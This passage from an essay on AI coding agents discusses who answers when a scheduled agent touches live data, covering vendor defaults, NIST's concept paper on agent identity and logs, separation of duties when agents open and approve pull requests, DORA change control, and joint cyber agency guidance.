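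The vendor arguably shares responsibility for the run. An agent's behavior can change even when the workflow file doesn't, because the vendor can replace the model behind it. Vendors also choose the defaults. For example, a new Claude Code scheduled task includes all the outside services the user has connected, and the agent can write to them unless the user removes them or the run has to stop and ask. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, national cyber agencies address organisations that design and develop agents as well as those that deploy and operate them, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

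The vendor can reply that it didn't store the live password with the test settings and had no way to know it was there. Anthropic advises users in its documentation to give each task only the access it needs. Dividing responsibility by what each party controls seems fairest. The vendor would answer for its defaults and for any safeguard that fails to work as described, and the customer would answer for the credentials it supplies. Whether the customer could recover any money would depend on its contract and the applicable law.

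A fourth proposal is to give agents their own identities and logs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put this on the agenda of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing each action to the agent's identity, and then to the human authority that delegated the permission. If the agent in the example had used its own database account, the database log would have identified it at once. An administrator could also revoke that account without affecting anyone else.

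This proposal provides evidence that the other three positions need, but it doesn't replace a responsible person, because an account can't restore data or explain a decision. The link to the delegating person also has to stay current, or investigators will trace the agent's account to Dana.

### Rules on approval, identity and logs

Auditors commonly look for separation of duties, meaning that the person who makes a sensitive change can't also approve it. GitHub's rule for automations supports this by treating the creator as the author. But if a service account opens the pull request, GitHub doesn't treat the person who wrote the agent's instructions as the author, so that person may be able to approve the result unless another rule prevents it.

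When a Cursor automation runs under its creator's identity, it opens pull requests in that person's name, and a Cursor agent with approvals enabled approves them as `cursor`. Two accounts then appear on a change that one person may have set up alone. An auditor who checks only that the author and approver have different names would miss this. A company can prevent it by requiring approval from a person who neither wrote the agent's instructions nor started the run.

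The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and many other financial firms to control changes to their computer systems. A repair agent's change to such a system presumably needs the same evidence of testing and approval as an engineer's. A general instruction to "fix failing tests", approved in January, would be weak evidence that anyone had approved a particular change in September.

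The recent guidance on agents is not binding in itself. NIST's document is a draft concept paper that proposes a project. NIST (2026) accepted comments on it until April 2, on topics including the "auditing and non-repudiation of AI agents". Non-repudiation means keeping evidence strong enough that a party can't later deny an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. That suggests considerable demand for a standard, but a company can't yet show an auditor that it complies with one.

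Six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued their guide on May 1. In its announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) lists "accountability gaps," privilege escalation and emergent behaviors among the risks of agents. The guide is advisory, but a customer could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

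A company's written policy, or its answer to a survey about that policy, is poor evidence of who would respond to an incident. A manager can truthfully report that every agent has an owner even if the register lists someone who has left the company. The company can learn more by picking a nightly run from the previous month and trying to name its actor, the person who receives its notices, the budget that pays for it and a current employee who could disable it that evening. It can also check whether the session log shows which database the tests used.
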